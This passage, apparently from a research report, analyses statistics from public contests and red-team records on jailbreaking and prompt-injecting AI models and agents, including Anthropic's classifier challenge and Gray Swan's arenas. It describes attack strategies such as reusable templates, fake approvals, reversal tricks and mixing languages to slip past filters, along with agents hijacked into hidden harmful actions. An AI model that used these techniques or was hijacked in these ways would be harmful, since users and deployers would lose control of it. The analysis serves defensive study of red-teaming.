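Attempts are spread even more unevenly across users on Crucible. The median user made 18 attempts and the mean was 128, because the most active users made thousands each. One of them made 37,698, almost 18% of the total. A curve of discoveries against total attempts would mostly reflect the habits of a few people. About 41% of users never solved anything. Only 2% of individual attempts succeeded, yet players eventually solved almost half of the puzzles they tried. The hardest puzzle drew 55,201 attempts from 311 people,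 and 14 of them solved it.

Mulla and colleagues focused mainly on automation. Players who used a program for at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried that way, compared with 47.6% for people working by hand. Only about 5% of the cases involved a program. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because the researchers began by labelling every session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and every session with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who lost interest after three tries therefore counted as a failure of manual work, so part of automation's lead may be due to persistence.

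The solving times need even more care. The paper gives a median of 1.5 minutes for manual solutions and 11.6 for automated ones, and describes manual work as 5.2 times faster, although those medians imply 7.7 times. It also lists average times for each puzzle in hours, but the unit is almost certainly minutes, because three of the averages for automated solutions exceed 5,000 and, by the paper's dates, those puzzles had been running for less than 4,300 hours. If the unit is minutes, successful manual players took about 25 hours on average to get from their first attempt at the hardest puzzle to a solution, including breaks, and automated ones took about five days. Working by hand isn't necessarily faster, though. As Mulla and colleagues point out, hardly anyone writes a program for a puzzle that takes five minutes, so the automated times come disproportionately from hard puzzles and from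 people who had already failed by hand.

One of their examples shows that a late success doesn't have to come from a new idea. An automated session solved a puzzle about a protected database on its 614th attempt, after trying small changes to the same few approaches. A person would probably have given up on those approaches after a few dozen tries, and they would have been logged as failures.

### Four solutions in the last two days

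In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge in which the attackers seemed to be failing completely until the last two days. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), players attacked a version of its Claude model protected by filters that check both what users ask and what the model answers. Each of the eight levels had a question about chemical weapons that the filters were supposed to block. The largest prize was for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight questions.

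Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work, an average of about 11 hours each. The count probably leaves out people who never passed the first level, since 339 is also the number who passed it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. One used a universal jailbreak, another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal, and the other two used approaches that didn't qualify as universal.

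If the four full solutions had been equally likely to arrive at any point in the week, the chance of all four arriving in the last two days would have been (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%. Anthropic left the filters unchanged, so a weaker defence can't explain the timing. But it takes time to get through eight levels, so a full solution on the first morning was unlikely. Anthropic also added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have attracted stronger players or persuaded existing ones to stay. Feedback from an automatic grader also let players improve on partial successes. Anthropic reported how many people passed each level but not how strategies changed during the week, so it is impossible to tell these explanations apart.

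The late solutions may have depended little on novelty. Most of the strategy types that Anthropic lists as most successful have counterparts in the 2023 HackAPrompt list. The winners may have combined or refined them in ways that nobody had tried, but the broad categories were mostly old. The main prize also encouraged this, since it paid $20,000 for one strategy that worked on all eight questions. A player who used a different strategy for each question would have shown more creativity but would not have won that prize.

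LLMail-Inject's scoring created a similar problem by giving more points to teams that solved a puzzle early. A team with a working attack had good reason to try it on the other 39 puzzles before devising a new attack. An organiser who wants variety could instead keep rewarding new kinds of solutions to a puzzle after someone has solved it.

### How many hours a general bypass takes

The hours attackers work before finding the first universal jailbreak may seem a good measure of a defence's strength. Before the public challenge, Anthropic ran a closed bounty on an earlier prototype, with 183 active participants, ten forbidden questions and up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one in two months. Anthropic put the effort at more than 3,000 hours. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242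 to 7,417. The researchers derived this estimate from usage logs and checked it against the hours participants reported in a survey.

The prototype looks stronger, with no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours against one in 3,700 for the later version. It was certainly stricter, since it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. But the hours alone are poor evidence of a difference. Suppose that a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours on average and that every hour has the same chance of producing one. The chance of finding none in 4,720 hours is then

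*e*^(−4,720/3,700) ≈ 0.28.

More than a quarter of such bounties would find nothing, even against a defence no stronger than the one in the public challenge. By the same formula, an average of 1,600 hours per success would give about a 5% chance of finding nothing, so the closed bounty is good evidence only against averages below about that level. The true uncertainty is wider, because the 3,700-hour figure is based on a single success and the late cluster of solutions suggests that an hour on the seventh day was more productive than an hour on the first.

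The number of hours needed to break a system also depends on who is attacking it. Participants in the closed bounty averaged about 26 hours each, more than twice as many as those in the public challenge, and someone's twentieth hour with a system may be much more productive than a newcomer's first. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a successor to these filters, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of it. An expert who has already broken an older version starts with working ideas, so breaking a new one quickly could reflect that experience more than a weak defence. A fair comparison of two systems would give equally experienced testers the same feedback on both, and would count the hours they had previously spent on similar systems.

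## Open competitions to attack AI agents: steady success, few strategies

A prompt injection attack hides instructions in material an AI model is supposed to work on, such as an email or a web page. It works because the model receives its user's requests and the outside material through the same channel and can't reliably tell them apart.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, runs public contests in this kind of attack. One of them, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, comes closer than the capture-the-flag contests to showing how attacks build up over time. For three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking agents built on 13 models. The 41 scenarios included email assistants, shopping bots and coding agents. According to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action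 and hid it from its user. Participants made 271,588 attempts, excluding exact duplicates, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Successes in a nearly straight line

For each model, the organisers plotted total successful attacks against the number of attempts. The lines were almost straight, and Dziemian concludes that more effort always produced more successes, with no sign of a plateau. This is bad news for anyone who deploys these agents, but weak evidence that the attackers kept having new ideas.

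Suppose the players invent nothing after the first day and only reword the same few tricks against a target that doesn't change. If each attempt has a 3.2% chance of working, every 1,000 attempts will bring about 32 successes, and the cumulative total will rise in a straight line for as long as they keep trying.

The contest made it easy to reuse attacks. The organisers removed only exact copies, so an old attack with one word changed counted as a new attempt, and players reused what had worked. New scenarios arrived in waves, so old attacks could succeed in new settings. When the organisers reran a sample of successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed, which suggests that a failed attack resubmitted with a trivial change might succeed by chance.

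The lines also show successes per attempt, not per day. If players had made half as many attempts in the third week as in the second, and had about half as many successes, the line would still have been straight. Dziemian's description of a roughly constant rate "throughout the competition" is supported only if it means a constant rate per attempt.

Several lines became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. The organisers suspect that players had found effective strategies and were reusing them, and for two models they link sharp bends to reusable templates. Suppose, for illustration, that players succeed 3% of the time until someone finds a template that works 20% of the time. If a tenth of all later attempts use it, the overall success rate rises to 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.7%. A single new idea would therefore make the line more than 50% steeper for all later attempts.

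With 13 models and 41 scenarios, there are at most 533 combinations, so at most 533 successes could have been the first against a given model in a given scenario. At least 8,115 successes, or 94% of the total, therefore repeated a result that a player had already achieved. Some of them may have done so in a new way, so this is not the share of attacks that used an old strategy. But it shows that the total can keep rising long after players have run out of new combinations to break. Opus 4.5, by contrast, still had many unbroken scenarios. Players beat it about 60 times in the main part of the contest, all in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and never in the other 24.

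### From 271,588 attempts to 27 strategies

To work out which strategies players had used, the organisers had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, describe up to eight strategies in each attempt, which produced more than 150,000 labels. They turned these into embeddings and sorted them into nearly 1,000 clusters with k-means, the same method that produced 500 groups for LLMail-Inject. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote a name and description for each cluster based on ten of its labels. Gemini 3 Pro condensed the descriptions into a short list, which the organisers checked by hand and settled at 27 strategies.

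| Level of detail | Number of kinds | Why there are this many |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 271,588 | The organisers removed exact copies |
| Labels | more than 150,000 | Gemini 3 Flash chose its own wording |
| Clusters | nearly 1,000 | K-means produces as many as the analyst requests |
| Strategies | 27 | Gemini 3 Pro condensed the list and people checked it |

Every exact text in this table appears once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt's text will be new is 100%. Even the rarest strategy, emotional manipulation, appears in 1,152 attempts. Because no strategy appears only once, the estimated chance of a new strategy is zero.

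We can learn little about the attackers from either figure. The first is 100% because the organisers deleted the copies, and the second is zero because they kept merging categories until 27 were left. A strategy that one person tried once would have been merged into a broader category before anyone counted it. The threshold for counting two entries as the same mattered in the student collections too, but here it determines whether the attackers appear to have endless new ideas or none left.

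A discovery curve would probably be most useful if it counted the nearly 1,000 clusters, but the organisers ranked strategies by how often they succeeded, not by when they first appeared. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US agency will receive competition data that include participants' attack strategies, so it may be able to draw this curve if the attempts are timestamped.

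Players apparently had little to gain from choosing an unusual strategy. Of the 27 strategies, 24 had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, while the rates for different models varied by a factor of 17. The strategies' rates are similar partly because the average attempt used four strategies and counted towards the success rate of each. The organisers also warn that someone who sends many attempts with the same strategy can distort its rate. They didn't adjust the data because they weren't sure how to correct for this.

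Even with so few strategies, players may still have had many attacks left to try. There are 17,550 ways to choose four strategies from 27, so working through combinations of known techniques could take someone years. The best combination also depended on the target. The three most successful strategies for coding agents, for instance, were mostly different from those for agents that used other tools.

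Mistaking quantity for variety can also weaken defences. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may repeat the same attack many times.

### Five templates, four of them from one person each

Attacks that use the same strategy can look very different, so the organisers also looked for templates, meaning attacks that worked in several scenarios with minimal changes. They compared successful attacks by their embeddings, linked any two with a similarity above 0.8, and kept the linked groups that covered at least three scenarios, which left five groups.

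| What the template resembles | Scenarios | Models | Attacks | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simulation | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| An official protocol | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| A formatted list of rules | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| A set of assigned values | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Ordinary content at first | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

The table understates how often players reused templates, because the organisers didn't search all 8,648 successes. They found these 117 attacks in a benchmark of 2,679 successes, from which they had removed duplicates and which included at most nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario. Someone who used a template 200 times in one scenario would therefore barely show up. The table doesn't show how much of the steady success came from templates, and only timing links them to the bends in the lines.

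The groups may also be looser than they seem, because the organisers merged chains of similar pairs, which Kornish and Ulrich avoided. The simulation group is fairly tight, with an average similarity of 0.92, but three others average only about 0.83 to 0.85.

The last column shows that four of the five groups each came from a different person, while nine people contributed to the fifth. The most productive of the four made a single template work in 21 scenarios. The organisers note that players may have arrived at similar templates because they already knew the same techniques. Even the four single contributors may have adapted something they had read elsewhere, so the groups show who brought a template into the contest, not necessarily who invented it.

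Successes also differ in how useful they are to a defender. When the organisers tested the benchmark's attacks on all the models, those that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model in this contest, worked on Opus 4.5. A running total counts both kinds equally, so a contestant who wants a high score may do better to collect easy successes than to look for an attack that works on the strongest model.

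### The 2025 competition: 1.8 million attempts

An earlier and much larger contest shows the same mixture of reuse and variety. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and roughly 62,000 of those attempts (3.4%) succeeded. That rate is close to the Arena's, but the contests used different models and rules, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

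New scenarios and agent abilities arrived in four weekly waves, so a rising total would be as hard to interpret as it was in the Arena. Zou and colleagues focused instead on how well attacks transferred between targets. Most successful attacks were closely tailored to one model and scenario, but a significant minority worked on several with minimal changes. They grouped attacks more strictly than in the Arena, linking them only if their similarity was above 0.9 and keeping only groups that covered at least five scenarios. One template, in which a player only had to swap in a different request, worked in 45% to 58% of all scenarios on three Google models.

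Zou and colleagues also found variety within a single scenario. They mapped the successful attacks on a shopping agent and found separate clusters that roughly matched broader strategies. Players had evidently found several ways to beat the same target, which a count of beaten scenarios would not show. The map does not show when in the competition they found each one.

As in LLMail-Inject, the scoring gave players a reason to reuse a working attack on other targets before devising a new one. On Gray Swan's (2025) final leaderboard, the top five tied at 924 unique successes and were ranked by speed. Since 924 is 21 × 44, they had probably succeeded in all 44 scenarios on 21 of the models, leaving out one that was added late. Those successes could have come from a dozen attack ideas or from hundreds.

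Zou and colleagues report that a few contestants satisfied the automatic judges without doing what the scenario intended, in one case by exploiting a word that two languages share. These tricks are creative, but a red team that counts them as new attacks on the agent will overstate what it has learned.

### AgentBeats: ten clusters of winning attacks

In the AgentBeats Security Arena, AI agents designed by people wrote the attacks. Each of 22 teams built one agent to attack and another to defend, and all the agents ran on the same open model. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes the final phase, which had 17,585 battles in 21 scenarios that the organisers had held back until then. The organisers sorted the 1,433 winning attacks into ten clusters.

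Four of the clusters contained 664 attacks, or 46% of the total. Attacks from each of these four succeeded in several scenarios, and together they covered 14 of the 21 scenarios. For example, a fake approval worked both on an agent that handled expenses and on one that ordered industrial supplies. The other six clusters were each concentrated in a single scenario, so a tester who used only the widely useful approaches would have missed them.

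Lambda concludes that more attempts do not necessarily mean better coverage. One scenario, in which an agent sorted emails, was vulnerable to attacks from three clusters. A red team that made another thousand attempts in the style of one cluster could become very confident about that style and still know nothing about the other two. The same would be true of human testers who had all settled on one approach.

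About 9% of the winning attacks were nearly identical to one that failed (a similarity of at least 0.95), sometimes differing by a single word. This helps explain how contestants can keep succeeding without new ideas, since repeatedly rewording a failed attack will occasionally produce one that works. It also means that a failed attack is poor evidence that its strategy has stopped working.

The small number of clusters may reflect the model the 22 teams shared more than their imagination, just as separate sessions with one chatbot produced similar product ideas. Lambda reports that the same clusters dominated in early tests with three stronger models from different companies, but gives no figures. The teams' designs did matter. One team that had built specialised attacks for different types of scenario fell at least 13 places when the organisers switched to the new scenarios. Another that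 had given its agent a general set of approaches to choose from rose at least 13 places. A human tester who has specialised in one target may likewise look more inventive than they are until the target changes.

### What one more tester adds

The number of participants is a poor guide to how much work a contest contains. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. These are the approximate averages that follow:

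| | 50 most active people | Other 414 people |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per person | 4,800 | 80 |
| Successes per person | 150 | 2.5 |

Both groups would have the same success rate, which suggests that the leaders had more successes mainly because they made more attempts. However, the 50 people with the most attempts may not be exactly the 50 with the most successes.

If the organisers had added 100 people like the other 414, the contest would have had 22% more participants but only about 250 more successes, an increase of 3%. Adding 100 people drawn at random from the same kind of crowd would have produced more successes, because about 11 of them would have belonged to the prolific group. Most of the added successes would have come from those 11, and the organisers would not have known in advance who they were.

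Successes were also heavily concentrated among a few people in the 2025 contest. The top ten, about 0.5% of the participants, had 8,955 unique successes between them, at least 14% of the total. The top five each had about 30 times as many successes as the average participant.

Counting successes can still undervalue less active people. Someone who makes 80 attempts may try a strategy that none of the leaders has thought of, while a leader may make thousands with one template. The organisers could check this by counting the strategies or clusters that each person introduced. The four people who each supplied a template show roughly why a large crowd might help. If the organisers had picked 50 of the 464 participants at random, the chance of including at least one of the four would have been about 37%. With 200 participants, it would have been 90%. Somebody else might have come up with the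 same templates if those four had been left out, but a small team clearly runs a greater risk of missing an unusual contributor.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, provide a more direct comparison between a crowd and its best members. Over 500 people entered their contest to attack agents, some with defences and some without. For 29 combinations of model and defence, the researchers could compare the players with a program that automatically searched for attacks:

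| Attacker | Share of the 29 combinations beaten |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best person who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program | 69% |

Only three people tried all 29 combinations, and the program did better than two of them. The crowd got a perfect score only because other people succeeded on combinations that the best all-rounder had failed.

This is good evidence for using more than one attacker, but it doesn't prove that the others had different ideas. Suppose 100 people all use the same trick, and each has an independent 5% chance of making it work. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. The search program had only one run of up to 800 queries at each combination, and Nasr and colleagues expect it would benefit from several runs. Effort also differed, since people could spend days on one combination and a few minutes on another.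 An analyst would have to compare the strategies behind the successes to tell whether they came from a variety of ideas or from extra tries.

Nasr and colleagues warn that inexperienced people, or people who repeatedly submit the same thing, may account for the vast majority of attempts in an open contest. The prizes may have encouraged more repetition. Players earned $200 for the shortest successful prompt on a challenge, and a rival could take the money with a shorter one. The researchers intended this to encourage innovation, but HackAPrompt's winners had shown that much of the effort in such a contest can go into shortening an existing attack.

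The results contain another possible sign of reuse. The researchers ran each challenge with and without a defence. In the challenge with PromptGuard, a filter that tries to detect injections, players had a higher success rate with the filter than without it on five of the six models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 23.8% with the filter and 9.3% without. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. Perhaps players worked out an attack on the undefended version and reused it on the defended one, or perhaps stronger players spent more time on the defended version. Either explanation would make the success rate a misleading measure of how hard it was for players to invent an attack.

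Every attacker failed in a small 2026 contest in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and make it leak a secret (Willison, 2026). About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts. At the Arena's 0.5% success rate for Opus 4.5, that many attempts would have produced about 30 successes.

The assistant ran on a newer model, Opus 4.6, and had only one secret to protect. Arena players could also see the agent's whole conversation, which makes it much easier to improve an attack. But the number of attempts per person may matter just as much. Irarrázaval's visitors averaged three attempts each, whereas successful LLMail-Inject teams needed an average of 89 to get past even the easiest of three detectors. Two thousand people who each try the first few ideas that come to mind may try fewer kinds of attack than 20 people who keep going.

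### The 2026 relaunch

In March 2026, Dziemian announced plans for quarterly competitions with new scenarios and the latest models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company relaunched its Arena in October for AI agents, with $300,000 in prizes. That is more than seven times the prize money of the earlier three-week contest, so the new Arena may attract different people, and each may spend more hours on it. More successes would therefore not show that attackers had become more inventive.

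A series of contests could show whether attackers run out of new strategies, which a single contest leaves open, as long as the organisers keep the sameness threshold constant. They could sort each round's attacks by the same list of 27 strategies, with an extra category for anything that doesn't fit, and have people check that category by hand. If its share shrank from round to round among returning players but not among new ones, the returning players would be running out of new strategies while newcomers still brought some. Keeping a few old scenarios and models in every round would help show whether a change came from the players or from their targets.

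## Red-team records: how varied the attacks are and who supplies the variety

Contests reward success, so players have good reason to repeat whatever works. Some organisations have also published records of attacks by crowdworkers, volunteers, students and professional testers, whom they often asked for varied attacks. These records usually identify who made each attack, so they are better than contest data for finding the people who bring in new ideas. Whether an idea counts as new depends on how the analyst measures variety.

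### Ways to measure variety

The simplest measures of variety compare wording. A score called Self-BLEU measures how many short runs of words a prompt shares with the others in a set, so a lower score means more variety. But a translated prompt shares almost no words with the original and would count as new, although the trick is the same.

Embeddings are supposed to solve this problem by comparing meanings. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes a common diversity score, the average distance between all pairs of texts. Terwiesch and colleagues applied it to product ideas.

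An embedding reflects an attack's topic as well as its method, so a tester who uses the same fictional framing to ask about ten forbidden topics may well get a higher diversity score than one who tries ten different tricks on one topic. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that pursuing this kind of diversity doesn't necessarily produce different styles of attack.

One remedy is to hold the topic fixed. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), which studies automated attackers, compares only attacks aimed at the same forbidden behaviour, then averages the results over 25 behaviours. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) subtracts the embedding of the original prompt from that of each successful prompt derived from it, then measures how much these differences vary. Human testers rarely start from a written prompt, but an analyst could instead subtract the embedding of the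 undisguised request from that of the attack.

Even with the topic fixed, the average distance between pairs of attacks doesn't show how many kinds of attack a record contains. If attacks that use the same trick are treated as identical, 100 attacks split evenly between two tricks that are 1 apart score 0.51, while 100 attacks split evenly among ten tricks that are all 0.5 apart score only 0.45. The average also changes little when someone makes a rare find. An attack of an entirely new kind, added to a record of 100, is in only 100 of the 5,050 pairs. The distance from each attack to the closest earlier one is a better measure of novelty.

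Clustering gives a count, but the count can grow with the amount of data. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) clusters successful requests by topic and, separately, the tactics behind them, which gave 14 topic clusters and nine families of tactics. A more aggressive setting of the same program produced more successes and 24 topic clusters, but these divided about the same range of harms more finely. Each cluster also needed at least 15 members, so a tactic that had worked 14 times could not form one. This minimum removes the rare kinds that the Good–Turing and Chao estimates rely on.

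People can recognise a trick that an embedding misses, but they often disagree about it. In Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to make image generators produce unsafe pictures from innocent-looking prompts, participants labelled their own attacks and five trained raters then labelled them again. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler*, report both sets of labels for about 1,500 submissions:

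| Kind of attack | Participants' own labels | At least three of five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive terms | 360 | 265 |
| Visual similarity, such as ketchup for blood | 210 | 87 |
| Unsafe combination of safe ideas | 164 | 1 |
| Coded language or symbols | 147 | 336 |

The participants knew what they had been trying to do, but the raters saw only the prompt and the picture. Combining safe ideas is a common strategy according to one group's labels but appears only once in the other's.

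Labels can also mix topics with methods, and a campaign that has caused a dozen kinds of damage may have used only one method. To keep the two separate, *ASPIRE* labels every exploit three times: by the damage it does, how the attacker inserts the instructions, and where the attacker hides them.

### Anthropic's crowd of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a large early record of human attacks. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's research models to say harmful things. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the success rates are now only of historical interest, but the record is still useful for studying how a crowd divides up the work.

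Most attacks were conversations of one to four turns. Anthropic gave the workers a short list of example topics, asked them to be creative and told them to stick to one topic per conversation. Ganguli and colleagues used a model's internal representation of each conversation to plot it as a point on a two-dimensional chart, then labelled the visible clusters by hand. The clusters they describe include discriminatory remarks, advice on violence, animal abuse, subtle misinformation and 916 attempts to extract personal information.

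The clusters are topics, so the map is good evidence that the crowd covered many subjects but weak evidence of how many strategies they had. The same fictional framing could appear in every cluster, and one cluster could contain several unrelated tricks. Reviewers also tagged a sample of 1,000 conversations by topic, and they used the tag "Other" so often that Ganguli and colleagues doubted any fixed list would be complete.

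About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, much like the 50 most active players in the Arena. They averaged about 620 attacks each, compared with 28 for everyone else. Ganguli and colleagues say that workers could complete at least two sets of five conversations an hour, so 620 attacks would take up to 62 hours. Dozens of people therefore kept going much longer than anyone in the brick experiments.

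Ganguli and colleagues estimated how effective each red-team worker was overall and found large differences. They did not report how workers' attacks changed with experience, which could have shown whether their ideas ran out. The public dataset gives each worker an anonymous number, but its documentation lists no field for the date or order of the attacks. The dataset also includes the short plan that workers wrote before each conversation. An analyst could label the strategies in these plans and check whether the 50 prolific workers used a greater number of distinct strategies than the other 274 combined.

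The way workers were paid gives some reason to doubt that these records show how varied their attacks could be. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so they made more per hour by working faster, and some saved time by writing one sentence with blanks and filling in different words.

The crowd also missed attacks that a few insiders found. Anthropic's staff attacked the models informally and discovered, among other things, that a model trained to be helpful would agree to play a malicious character and then produce offensive text. Ganguli and colleagues say this type of attack does not appear in the released data, although the crowd made 7,871 attacks on models trained that way. Nobody in the crowd tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, either. This is strong evidence that a large record of attacks can be incomplete. The staff knew how the models worked,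 which probably helped them more than any difference in creativity.

Code attacks may be missing simply because Anthropic didn't tell workers they were allowed, choosing to say less to leave room for creativity. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 works on red teaming, 38 of them about human testers, and argue that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. They also took the instructions from five human exercises, including Anthropic's, rewrote them in 45 versions and gave them to an AI attacker. Across 22,500 attacks, the wording affected the success rate. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a harm very broadly or very precisely than when they were moderately specific, and instructions with examples were associated with more successes.

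This experiment measured success, and its attackers were programs, so it can't show how instructions affect the variety of people's ideas. But a manager whose testers have all stopped producing new strategies could try changing the instructions before replacing them. If a single sentence about code leads to many new attacks, the testers had not run out of ideas.

### Adversarial Nibbler's newcomers

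Adversarial Nibbler came closer to testing what new people add, because its organisers noticed who was missing from the first round and tried to recruit them. That round ran from July 1 to October 10, 2023. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-image pairs. One enthusiast tried about 7,161 prompts, more than half of the total, and supplied about 37% of the submissions. Quaye and colleagues analysed only a random sample of this person's work so that their habits would not dominate the results.

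The participants still used attacks that the organisers had not listed. They chose "no concrete attack" or "other" for 56% of submissions, and their written explanations revealed two new families of attack. One was word play, such as stating that something is absent when the model tends to ignore the word "not". The other exploited gaps in models' knowledge of religion, culture and history. These families were new to the organisers, but they may have appeared early in the round, and participants may already have known them.

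The organisers also rewarded variety through a "creativity score", which raised a participant's total for using many kinds of attack, causing many kinds of failure and covering a wide range of meanings. By far the largest bonus went to people with few near-duplicates, as measured by how many characters would have to change to turn one of their prompts into another. Participants could therefore earn it by rewording the same idea thoroughly enough. Copying a rival's idea would not lose anyone points, because the organisers compared each person's prompts only with that person's other prompts.

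Website traffic suggested that about 57% of the first round's participants were in North America, 21% in Asia and 13% in Europe, with almost nobody in Africa. For the second round, from October 2023 to January 2024, the organisers held events and online sessions for people in sub-Saharan Africa. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) reports that 83 of the 111 participants came from that region. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes a later project, PLACES, that worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two parts of India.

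| Collection | Participants | Prompt–image pairs | Main regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nibbler, first round | 88 who submitted | 1,518 | North America, Asia, Europe |
| Nibbler, second round | 111 | about 3,000 | Sub-Saharan Africa |
| PLACES | at least 524 | 26,139 | Ghana, Nigeria, India |

The newcomers in the second round wrote prompts in Yoruba, Igbo, Swahili, Hausa and Pidgin English, referred to local ethnic groups, and used slang that the first group would not have known. They also saw harm where others might not. For example, some considered an image of a cat's eye potentially unsafe because of local associations between cats and witchcraft.

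Fewer of these finds are new strategies. A Yoruba prompt about a child playing with ketchup uses the first round's visual trick in another language. Only 127 of 3,716 prompts, about 3%, used African languages. The organisers had also set themes for the round, including visual similarity and prompts in native languages, so some of the change came from their suggestions. The newcomers clearly added knowledge of words and of what people in their communities would find harmful. Counting only strategies would miss most of this contribution, while counting every new language as a strategy would exaggerate it.

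PLACES provides more evidence that new people widen the range of harms. Participants reported pictures that broke local laws, ignored customs such as touching an elder's feet as a greeting, or showed acts forbidden at particular holy places. The first Nibbler round had already included violations of religious dietary rules, but its violations were less varied. When Rastogi and colleagues grouped the prompts by their embeddings, prompts about violence, nudity and professions came from every region, while other clusters came almost entirely from one or two regions.

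Only 83 prompts in PLACES matched any of the 2,396 in an earlier Nibbler dataset, which the PLACES paper takes as evidence that most of its data is new. This is weak evidence, since people rarely write exactly the same sentence twice. The map of the two datasets can also mislead, because one person's obsession can look as varied as the work of a whole region. A large part of the Nibbler data lay far from everything in PLACES, and most of that part came from one submitter.

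Mixing languages within a prompt is the best candidate for a new strategy, because it might get a forbidden request past a filter trained mostly on English. Rastogi and colleagues tested this by translating mixed-language prompts into English and running both versions through two safety filters:

| Filter | Blocked only in English | Blocked only in the mixed version |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2.1% | 1.6% |
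| Perspective API | 5.3% | 5.0% |

They emphasise the middle column, which shows prompts that got through because they mixed languages. But mixing languages caused almost as many prompts to be caught, so on average it barely helped. A patient attacker could still look for the particular prompts where it works.

PLACES can't show how much of the variety came from the participants' backgrounds, because the students were also coached. They first attended workshops and brainstormed prompts based on local metaphors. Their supervisors then gave them daily feedback, and every month the researchers picked out original submissions as examples to follow and repetitive ones as examples to avoid. A fair test would give the same coaching to a new group similar to the original Nibbler participants.

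For each region except Nigeria, where few participants had left written comments, Rastogi and colleagues asked a language model to find 20 themes in the comments, then 20 more, then another 20. The themes in the last batch overlapped so much that the researchers considered the list exhausted. At most, this shows that the model had found all the themes it could in the existing comments. It doesn't show whether the students had run out of ideas.

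### What a second or third attacker adds

Nibbler's organisers changed the crowd between rounds. A relay, in which several people attack the same target one after another, can show what each additional person contributes. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, used a relay of up to three testers, organised by Scale AI. The testers tried to make four specially defended models comply with 240 harmful requests. A second tester took over if the first only partly succeeded, and a third if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. Each had up to 30 minutes and started afresh, without seeing what the others had tried.

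Testers broke between 52% and 88% of the requests, depending on the defence. These rates are for the relay as a whole, so they don't show what the second and third testers added. Separate rates for each tester would also need careful interpretation, because the second person received requests that the first had nearly broken, and the third received those where a colleague had claimed a success that didn't hold up. Any extra successes could also come from the extra half hour rather than the new person. To distinguish the two, Li and colleagues would have needed some first testers to continue for another 30 minutes.

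Li and colleagues report something similar for machines. They ran six attack programs on the same 240 requests and counted how many requests at least one program broke. The last column shows the total expected if the programs succeeded independently, calculated from their separate success rates.

| Defence | Best single program | All six together | If successes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
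| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 11.9% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 86.5% |

As the two middle columns show, using all six programs instead of only the best one raised the success rate by at least about half and in some cases almost doubled it, so different kinds of attacker evidently break different requests. The gain is smaller than it would be if the programs' successes were independent, partly because some requests are harder for any attacker. But these programs differ in design much more than two testers with the same training do. Scale's testers were all native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees, and most had already worked on at least three leading language models, so the third tester may have added much less than a third program would.

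In an optional survey, the testers described how their tactics changed. Several had a favourite. One relied heavily on a reversal trick, asking for the opposite of what they wanted, against two of the defences. A third defence was almost immune to it, so the tester had to find a new approach, and found one that worked which they hadn't thought of while the old trick was succeeding. Another tester invented and named a tactic that used a fake scholarly article. These are only anecdotes, but they are evidence that experienced people can still have ideas when they need them. They also suggest that a tester who keeps repeating one trick may have no reason to stop.

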